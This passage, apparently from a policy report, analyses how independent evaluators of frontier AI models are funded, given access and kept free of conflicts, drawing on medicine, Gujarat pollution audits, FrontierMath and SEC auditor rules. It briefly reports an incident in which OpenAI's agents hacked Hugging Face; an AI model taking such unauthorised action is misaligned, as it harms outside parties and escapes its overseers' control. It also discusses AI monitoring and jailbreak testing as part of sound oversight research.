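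The developer should not be able to suppress a bad result, whoever runs the test. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive information from an evaluator's report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would disclose whether the removals mattered to its conclusions. If a rival is involved, the third party could decide what counts as sensitive, because the developer would call too much of the report secret and the rival would call too little of it secret.

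Finally, the two laboratories could open their models to each other on equal terms. Each would then have something to lose by misusing what it saw. Mutual access is the only one of these arrangements that laboratories have tried, but they tried it through APIs, and in 2026 even that failed at the contract stage. Sharing weights would expose far more. It would also suit only companies of similar strength, because a small laboratory with an older model has little to offer in return. Ehsan warns that if two dominant companies certify each other, they could make it harder for newcomers to compete but not make AI much safer. Each company might also criticise the other's model gently because its own would be reviewed next.

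A developer could reduce the competitive risk by making rivals wait, much as UK Biobank makes other researchers wait nine months when a company has paid for new data. The model's design would be less valuable by then, but so would the rival's findings, because most users might have moved on to a newer model. The third-party test is the best of these options for the claim in this case, because the rival can challenge the evidence while the model is still in use, and the developer doesn't have to trust the rival's researchers to forget what they saw. If the rival cannot say in advance what it expects to find, a separated team working on the developer's premises would be more useful, but the developer would have to accept that the team will probably leave knowing some of its secrets.

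## Commercial evaluation firms and the question of who pays them

A neutral third party can settle a dispute between two laboratories over a safety claim, but somebody has to pay for the test. Most evaluation firms have no frontier model of their own to improve, so a developer risks less by showing its weights to them than to a competitor. The bigger worry is that an evaluator's hope for more work from the developer, or just for another invitation to test its models, could bias its findings.

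### Who tests frontier models, and on whose money

Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits. METR studies the abilities and risks of frontier models, and its standard policy is to take no payment from developers for its independent assessments. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

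For-profit companies do the same kind of work. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, raised money from investors including Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its onsite assessors in November 2026. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture.

An evaluator's legal form is a poor guide to its independence. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, has a product for analysing AI agents' behaviour, and the evaluator Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. A non-profit that sold such a tool to a developer and then assessed that developer would have much the same conflict of interest as a company with shareholders.

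Developers mostly engage evaluators either by volunteering for an assessment or by commissioning and paying for one, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Payment can create a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator may still face limits on what it can report, because the developer sets the terms in both cases.

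Some developers also give evaluators free use of their models. METR spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on a single investigation in 2026. Adan and colleagues, who study control over the resources used in AI tests, count such credits as only partly under an evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts.

Grants have problems too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to meet demand for assessments. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy donors' charities and former AI company staff tie many evaluators closely to the industry. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The essay makes a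 good case that the field is small and closely connected, but it does not show that a donor changed a finding. Shared backgrounds could also bias evaluators against a developer as easily as in its favour, because people with the same background may share the same fears about AI.

### How far access depends on goodwill

Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation relies on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", for example to confirm a company's safety claims or add expertise it lacks, but the developer usually decides when they are appropriate.

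The best evidence that this affects evaluators is a footnote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on an incident at OpenAI. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Its staff knew that their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by the report's main conclusions.

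METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its reasoning is defensible, because a harsh report that ended all outside investigations might leave the public knowing less. But METR took no fee from OpenAI, so a rule that covered only payments would not have addressed the pressure.

### The onsite assessments of 2026

The table gives the terms of the first two onsite, or "embedded", assessments, as METR and Charnock and colleagues describe them.

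| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Six days, over three visits |
| Staffing | One person from METR | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| Access | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted |
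| Limits | A single pilot covering a narrow range of activity, with no formal route described for escalating concerns | No ability to query the main model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data, and a scope that OpenAI defined |

The OpenAI assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the evaluators back twice, once to answer questions and once to provide a fuller dataset after they had complained of gaps. The three evaluators still had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR considered often unreliable.

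OpenAI could not stop the evaluators from describing the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. At the top of its report, METR stated whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. This gave readers some protection, though they had to rely on METR's judgement of what was important.

Both assessments covered the use of models inside a company rather than the weights themselves, so they are weak precedents for an evaluation firm that wants weights. They do show that a developer can let outsiders work on its premises with material it would not send them.

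In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to continuously hosting outside evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its results.

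Under Anthropic's fairly strict definition of independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic wrote the definition and decides who meets it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight.

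A permanent team can follow a problem until the developer fixes it, while an evaluator who visits for six days cannot. But its members can also become friendly with the people they are judging. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Rotation takes time because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems.

### Evidence from medicine

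Researchers have studied the effect of funding much more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those funded in other ways.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The review found no clear difference in how often the two groups reported favourable results on harms, but it had too little data to rule out a large difference.

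These figures do not prove that the money caused the difference. Manufacturers may pay for large trials only when a product already looks promising, and promising products should do well more often. The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most standard measures of trial quality, and they were better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who had received which treatment.

But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their results, which is harder to explain by sponsors choosing good products to test. A sponsor can also get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, and the standard quality measures do not catch this.

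The same could happen in AI testing. An evaluator could run every test correctly but choose easy attacks, stop before finding a jailbreak that works, or understate a worrying result. Readers of a paid evaluation should therefore look at which tests the evaluator chose and check the conclusions against the results. The size of any such effect in AI testing is unknown, because nobody has compared enough paid and unpaid evaluations of the same AI models to estimate it.

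### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Stronger evidence about cause and effect comes from pollution inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

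- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most.

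Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives were more to blame than the auditors' character. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together.

All four changes would be possible in AI testing, and repeating the measurements could be easier than it is at a factory. A second team can run the same prompts on the same version of a model, but a factory's output may have changed by the time an engineer returns to test its chimney.

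Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, and AI has no equivalent of either. AI evaluators do not agree on what a safe model is or how to test for one, so it is hard to pay them for accuracy. If an evaluator reports no sign of deception and a second team also finds none, they may both have missed it.

With hundreds of plants and many auditors, the regulator could assign work at random without much loss. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a random draw might send a biology specialist to examine a model's cyber abilities. It would be better to draw at random from a short list of evaluators qualified for the particular test.

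Finally, Gujarat's plants could not refuse an audit. Central payment removes an auditor's fear of losing a fee, but an AI evaluator may also fear losing access, so a developer that could still turn evaluators away would keep much of its influence over them.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over developer funding of AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published it in November 2024. The first version of its paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

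On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about that support.

The matter became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept this agreement.

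Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check whether a model did much worse on them. In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the publicly released o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated in December. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

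No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's money changed a score. The secrecy caused the damage, because readers in December could not consider the arrangement when they judged the result. Requiring disclosure at publication would have solved that problem, but OpenAI would still have owned a test on which it was publishing its own results. The set of hidden solutions was therefore the more useful reform.

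### Paying evaluators from a common fund

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a developer should pay for its evaluation but not choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues also draw on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to give high ratings, and investors relied on ratings that hid the risk. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for auditors in this way.

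Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay fees into a fund. An administrator independent of the companies and evaluators would choose and pay a qualified evaluator for each job. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These tests would serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

Under the voluntary plan in Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pool money in an "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum would gather the founding members and provide the first money. This fund could start sooner than one that needs a new law, but developers would have a strong influence on it from the beginning and could stop paying if they did not like the results.

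The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board for about six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on the company for more. The overseer of American company auditors has a steadier income because the law requires public companies to pay its fees.

Evaluators would also benefit from a compulsory fund. Chowdhury, who co-wrote the plan, runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. That is a reason to examine the plan's costs carefully, though people who do this work are the most likely to know where the pressure comes from.

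A fund would also have little effect if developers could refuse the evaluator it chose. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitrator make binding decisions in access disputes, and letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second idea is simpler and could start at once. If a developer withheld information, the evaluator would then report that publicly instead of giving the developer a clean result.

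### Rules that forbid conflicts and rules that disclose them

By late 2026, evaluators, two American states and the EU had all written rules about independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on onsite work, followed in September. Kalkar and colleagues describe the state laws.

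| Rule | Words on independence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, section 2.2 | The developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" | Forbids control by the developer under test |
| AEF-1, section 2.4 | The evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest" | Requires disclosure |
| Conditions for onsite work | Evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them" | Forbids the conflict, but without legal force |
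| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" | Forbids the conflict for compulsory yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Makes independence a condition of a voluntary state designation |
| California AB 1405 | Creates an "AI Auditor Registry" | Requires auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| EU code of practice | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Requires independence, with exceptions |

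Under AEF-1, a developer may not control its evaluator, and staff who own shares in the company under test, or whose close family do, should not take part. The evaluator can keep most other conflicts if it discloses them. It must also have enough access, computing power and time, and be free to choose its methods and interpret the results. This is sensible, because an evaluator with no financial ties can still produce a useless report if it has only a weekend to test a model.

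Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but not people who have recently left or are about to join. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job there, but METR could still correctly answer "no" to the checklist's question about this. METR appears to have disclosed the talks in the same report, although the checklist did not require it.

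Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about recent competing interests, and *PNAS*, for example, asks for those from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period. Banning everyone with recent ties would be much harder, and Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket exclusion impractical because so few people have the necessary expertise.

Another gap is that Section 2.2, which bars control by the developer under test, does not mention control by its rivals. Goodfire, for example, agreed to assess OpenAI after Anthropic had invested in it. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority investor often can't control a company. OpenAI also presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire. Readers who did not know about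 it might still take Goodfire's criticism of OpenAI more seriously than they should.

The conditions for onsite work are stricter. Frontier companies may not own or govern the evaluator, and no payment may depend on its findings. The ban on "other significant commercial business" covers an evaluator that also sells consulting or software to AI companies. But the word "other" seems to exempt fees for the evaluation itself, however large. To address reliance on those fees, the letter separately calls for funding that would continue even if an evaluator reached unflattering conclusions, but it does not specify who would provide the money.

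More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including the heads of several evaluation organisations that could gain work if companies followed it. Prominent academics also signed it, and its conditions would restrict evaluators' income as well as create demand for their work.

Illinois has the strongest rule in the table because large frontier developers will have to obey it. SB 315 requires each of them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor must be financially independent, which is in some tension with being retained, since the developer normally pays whoever it retains. If any payment counted against independence, hardly anyone could do the audit, so the requirement probably excludes only financial ties that go beyond the audit fee, such as part-ownership or heavy reliance on a single customer. A regulator or court may have to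 decide when such ties are large enough to disqualify an auditor.

Another part of SB 315 requires developers only to disclose, in a published framework, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could comply by honestly describing a weak arrangement.

California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to a state agency to be designated as independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to hire one. Its main effect may be on reputation, since a developer that used an undesignated evaluator might have to explain why. AB 1405's register should help the public see who audits AI, though registration does not by itself make an auditor independent.

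Developers that sign the EU code of practice commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code's definition of independence covers financial dependence as well as control over conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what these evaluators should have to show. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while the field is small, but combined with strict independence rules, it could leave some models with no outside evaluation.

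### A firm with one large customer

Suppose a for-profit evaluation firm earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from Developer A. The firm asks A for the weights of A's newest model, to test whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. It then asks Developer B, A's main rival, for the same access. Judging these requests again means using rules written for another purpose, since most of the rules above define who counts as independent, not who may receive weights.

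Developer A has little commercial reason to refuse the firm access, because it already knows the firm and the firm has strong reasons to keep A's secrets. The danger is that the firm will write too lenient a report. Even if the firm waived the $200,000 it would normally charge for this test, it would still have $5.8 million a year to lose by offending A, so looking only at the test fee would miss nearly all of the conflict.

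AEF-1 would probably allow the work if the firm disclosed its income from A. Control usually means the power to direct an organisation, which a big customer does not automatically have, though someone could argue that providing 60% of the firm's revenue amounts to "financial control" because A could probably bankrupt it by leaving. Under the conditions for onsite work, eligibility depends on what A is paying for. The firm is eligible if all $6 million is for evaluations, because of the word "other", but should be ineligible if $2 million of it is for fixing the problems the firm finds.

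That distinction makes some sense, because a firm that sells repairs may later have to judge its own work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators sell no such services to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But the distinction doesn't address the firm's reliance on A for income, which is equally large in both cases. The Illinois test addresses it better. A firm that could not survive without A is hard to describe as financially independent of it, so the firm should not conduct A's yearly audit. The firm would probably fail the EU code's test for the same reason.

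The firm has no income from developer B to protect, and it might please its main customer, developer A, by finding fault with B's model. It could also reveal details of B's design to A, even by accident. The firm therefore has both a findings conflict and something close to a competitor conflict, although it builds no models itself.

The rules are less clear about evaluating B. AEF-1's ban on control does not cover a rival of the company under test, so the firm would only have to disclose its relationship with A. The EU code mainly concerns dependence on the developer that commissions the evaluation, and the firm does not depend on B. The Illinois law could exclude the firm if auditors must be financially independent of all frontier companies, but not if they need only be independent of the one they audit. The conditions for onsite work refer to business with frontier companies in general,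 so $2 million of consulting for A would also count against the firm at B.

A strict rule of commercial independence, like the one for researchers in the EU's Digital Services Act, would exclude the firm from both. That would remove the conflicts created by the firm's income, but it would also shut out a team that may know more about testing weights than anyone else available, along with nearly every other for-profit evaluator.

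A limit on income from a single customer seems like a good compromise, but AI evaluation firms could find it harder to meet than accountants do. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, and normally requires the firm to step down after five. Accountants have thousands of possible clients. An AI evaluation firm whose only customers were five frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its income from each and exceed the 15% limit with all of them.

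A common fund would help more, because the firm could then earn money from evaluations that no developer could take away. Until one exists, A could give the firm access to its weights in a secure enclave, as a contractor that helps with A's own testing. A should describe the results as its own testing, done with a contractor's help, and have an evaluator with no large contract from A test the claim separately.

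B should look for another evaluator first. If nobody else has the skills, the firm could agree the tests with B in advance, run them in an enclave and keep the testing staff away from its work for A. A second evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the tests. This would probably catch an invented or exaggerated result, but it would be less likely to catch an unfair choice of tests, for example if the firm picked problems that A had already solved and B had not.

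## Consultancies and applicants with clients behind them

A consultancy can pass every check on itself and then share what it learns with a client that would fail them. It may have honest staff, a good research record and no AI model of its own, while its client is an insurer or a rival laboratory. A large consultancy may also work for the holder, the holder's competitors and the holder's customers at the same time.

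Health-data holders have faced this problem before. The marketing consultancy that bought hospital records in the years before care.data worked for drug companies. UK Biobank approved ReMark and Club Vita, which work for insurers and pension schemes.

### Affiliates, collaborators and processors

UK Biobank's 2022 access rules define three roles for organisations that work alongside an applicant. A paying client fits none of them.

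| Role | Who has it | What UK Biobank requires | Who answers for its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | A company in the same corporate group that works on the project | The applicant names it, and its researchers register | The applicant |
| Collaborator | A separate organisation that does part of the research | It registers, signs the contract and reports every year, and someone pays an extra fee for it | The collaborator |
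| Third-party processor | A contractor that does a specific piece of computing or analysis | The applicant names it in the annual report | The applicant |
| Paying client | Anyone who buys the applicant's advice | Nothing specific to clients | Nobody |

The definition of an affiliate depends on corporate control, so it covers a consultancy's parent company but not its biggest customer. Even the parent counts only if it works on the project, so a parent that just reads the results does not have to appear on any form.

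A consultancy can also be the processor. If a university hires one to run part of an analysis, the consultancy handles participants' data without registering as a researcher or showing that it is bona fide. UK Biobank relies on the university to control its contractor.

A consultancy cannot transfer or sub-license its right to use UK Biobank data, so it may not pass participants' records to a client. But it owns its findings and can sell advice based on them. The rule that UK Biobank sees papers before publication does not cover private briefings, so a client could have some findings long before anyone else.

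A consultancy might disclose its client in answer to the application form's question about conflicts of interest, if it considers the client a conflict. Our Future Health's rules would cover an insurer that funded the study, but their exception for an insurer's legally distinct research arm concerns ownership and does not address clients.

Data protection law distinguishes a "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", who follows the controller's instructions. UK Biobank treats approved researchers as controllers. If an insurer chose the question and the method, and a consultancy only carried out the work, the insurer would look much more like the controller. A data holder could then insist on assessing the insurer as the real applicant. However, UK Biobank's rules do not apply the distinction to clients, and a consultancy could get around it by suggesting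 the question itself.

### Flying Troika

*The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, gives the fullest account of an approved UK Biobank applicant that may have had clients behind it. The account concerns Flying Troika, the two-person research and consulting firm whose website listed finance and insurance first among its examples of work. The applicant's other registered business sold subscriptions to stock photographs.

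medConfidential asked what UK Biobank had done to find out whether the data would serve finance or insurance work. It also asked whether the company had used the data only on UK Biobank's platform or had received a copy. UK Biobank's public list of projects gives the institution, the lead researcher and a short summary, so outsiders can't answer either question.

As far as public records show, UK Biobank has not replied about Flying Troika specifically. Its rules provide a partial defence, since they allow small companies to apply and don't exclude a research company that also does consulting. Two people can do good machine-learning research, and medConfidential has not shown that any client received anything.

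UK Biobank's staff were supposed to consider the institution's website when they registered a researcher. The website mentioned insurance, which was reason enough to ask who else would get the results.

medConfidential looked briefly at four projects, which it chose largely at random, and thought only one seemed fine. Four is far too few to estimate how common such applicants are. One of the others belonged to Babylon, a digital health company that went bankrupt. A buyer of Babylon's business should not have inherited its access to the data, because the licence was not transferable, but Babylon could have sold its findings.

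### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty's evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe models during training, question staff and report incidents. This access need not include the weights, which a developer can keep from most of its own employees.

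Accenture owns Faculty, which it agreed to buy for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to "spin out" an evaluation practice. That phrase might suggest a new, separate company, but Anthropic's announcement describes a partnership led by an existing part of Accenture.

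Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Reuters combined the two amounts in its headline, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's investment is not a $1 billion fee for Accenture, but Anthropic will also pay for the evaluations directly, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic argued that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither yet existed.

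Accenture and Anthropic already had a lot of other business together. In December 2025 they announced that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to help clients adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said the two companies would also invest jointly in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design new AI products for clients. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

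Accenture is therefore Anthropic's evaluator, customer and sales partner, and also a partner of Anthropic's main competitor. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on onsite work, which said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture would fail that condition on any natural reading.

Accenture does better on a test of financial dependence. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole investment went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be around 0.3% of that revenue, far below the 15% at which accountants must take extra precautions. But the same sum would matter much more to Faculty, and Faculty's managers will decide how hard to look.

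The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's business installing Claude. Accenture has trained thousands of people to do that work, and clients could stop buying it if Claude were found to be unsafe. But Accenture also has reasons to be tough, because a client could blame it for recommending a dangerous model, and it can sell OpenAI's models if Claude turns out badly. Those reasons are stronger for faults that clients would notice, such as leaked documents, than for dangers that appear only inside Anthropic.

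Anthropic's case for choosing Accenture is that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. Anthropic also needed an evaluator before anyone had agreed on standards or a way to fund the work. It works with two other evaluators, METR and SecureBio, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. A lenient report from Accenture would be easier to spot if evaluators at these other organizations disagreed with Accenture's and could publish.

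Accenture's critics have ties too. Bak-Coleman points out that a board member of METR used to advise Transluce, and both organizations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. A rule against other commercial business would also shift work from large consultancies to the Forum's members. That is a reason to examine the rule carefully, but it doesn't make Accenture any more independent.

### What auditors may not sell

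Financial auditors have faced the same temptation for much longer, because a firm that approves a company's accounts can usually sell it other services. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates this conflict of interest through its auditor-independence rule, 17 CFR 210.2-01. Under the rule's general standard, an accountant isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt that the accountant could judge impartially. The rule also bans particular arrangements, including owning shares in the audit client and charging a fee that depends on the result.

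Congress tightened the limits on consulting by auditors after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts and exaggerated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Some of the $27 million was for tax and other services that auditors commonly provide, so the consulting fees were lower than that. But Andersen had approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and by objecting to them it would have risked losing the other work as well as the audit.

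The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A firm cannot keep an audit client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, run its internal audits or act as its management. It can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance, and it can sell the banned services to companies it does not audit.

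The Act would have left Enron's audit fee in place, and that fee alone made Enron an important client for Andersen. When Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron, they noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron provided less than 1% of the firm's worldwide income but mattered a great deal to the Houston office that audited it. A regulator who looked only at firm-wide income would have missed this, just as Accenture's revenue is a poor guide to how much Faculty depends on Anthropic.

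Arthur Andersen had already separated from one consulting business. Andersen Consulting, now Accenture, became a distinct unit in 1989 and left completely in 2000. Long before that final split, Arthur Andersen had begun building a new consulting practice. Separating auditing from consulting once does not stop the auditor from starting to sell consulting again, so a rule about what it may sell has to stay in force.

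If the SEC's rule for auditors applied to Accenture, its heavy use of Claude Code might be acceptable, because auditors may buy a client's products as ordinary customers. The joint investment and the shared effort to sell Claude would be much harder to defend, because the rule bars other direct business relationships between an auditor and its client. In 2004 an SEC judge banned Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had developed and marketed products with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. The case did not depend on finding any mistake in PeopleSoft's accounts.

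The distinction between buying a product and profiting from its sale would be useful to a developer choosing an evaluator, even though the SEC's rule doesn't cover AI evaluations and Accenture is not claiming to audit Anthropic's finances.

### Whether separation improved audits

The evidence that consulting fees damaged audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of adjusting their profits, such as just beating analysts' forecasts. But companies in difficulty may both adjust their profits and buy more advice, so the advice may not have caused the adjustment.

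*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examines the public warnings auditors are supposed to give when they doubt that a client can stay in business. Giving such a warning may drive the client away. Among struggling companies, the study found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to give one. Fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation may explain this.

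Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Their *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* found no clear link between corrections and auditors' fees for two of the services Congress had banned, financial computer systems and internal audit. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned about the business from the tax work. Corrections were somewhat more common among companies that bought miscellaneous other services.

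The best evidence for the ban concerns the work auditors hoped to sell later. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found that before the Act, companies about to buy much more from their auditors had poorer-quality accounts, and that this pattern disappeared afterwards. Congress changed many other things about auditing at the same time, including who inspects auditors, so the ban may explain only part of the change.

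These studies give a developer little reason to think that a consulting fee will corrupt an evaluator. But they suggest asking about expected sales as well as current ones, which matters when a consultancy hopes to install the model it is testing. AI evaluators also face less pressure to be honest than auditors. Investors can sue an auditor over false accounts, but few people yet have a clear way to sue over a careless AI evaluation.

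### A consultancy that wants the weights to advise a bank

Suppose a consultancy that installs a developer's models for clients asks for the weights of the newest one so that it can advise a bank. The bank is considering using the model to summarise loan applications for its credit officers. The developer has to find out what the bank wants to know, because "advising a bank" could cover very different work.

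| The bank's question | Type of request | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model summarise applications from men and women with the same finances differently? | Paid due diligence | The ordinary interface, with the bank's own test files |
| Can the developer afford to keep its prices low for five years? | Paid due diligence on the developer's business | None; the bank can negotiate a fixed price |
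| Can a model's internal activations show that it has left an important fact out of a summary? | Research, if the consultancy publishes the method | Activations, after a trial on an openly available model |

None of the three requires a copy of the weights. The weights would help with the question about prices, but improperly, because they would reveal the model's size and therefore roughly what it costs to run. The bank and every other client the consultancy advised could then bargain harder.

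Due diligence is a legitimate reason to examine a model, and a bank would be careless to skip it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that organisations which use AI need evidence about how it works in their own setting, but rarely have the information its developer has. Their example is Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software supplier for data that state auditors had requested. The auditors did not receive complete data on time, which delayed later audits.

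Their remedy would let a bank learn how the model performs for its purposes without receiving the developer's trade secrets. They cite the EU's AI Act as a partial precedent, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to share some technical information with companies that build on them. The developer should therefore help the bank, but through a process for customers rather than one for researchers.

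If the consultancy does apply as a researcher, the developer could set four conditions on its access.

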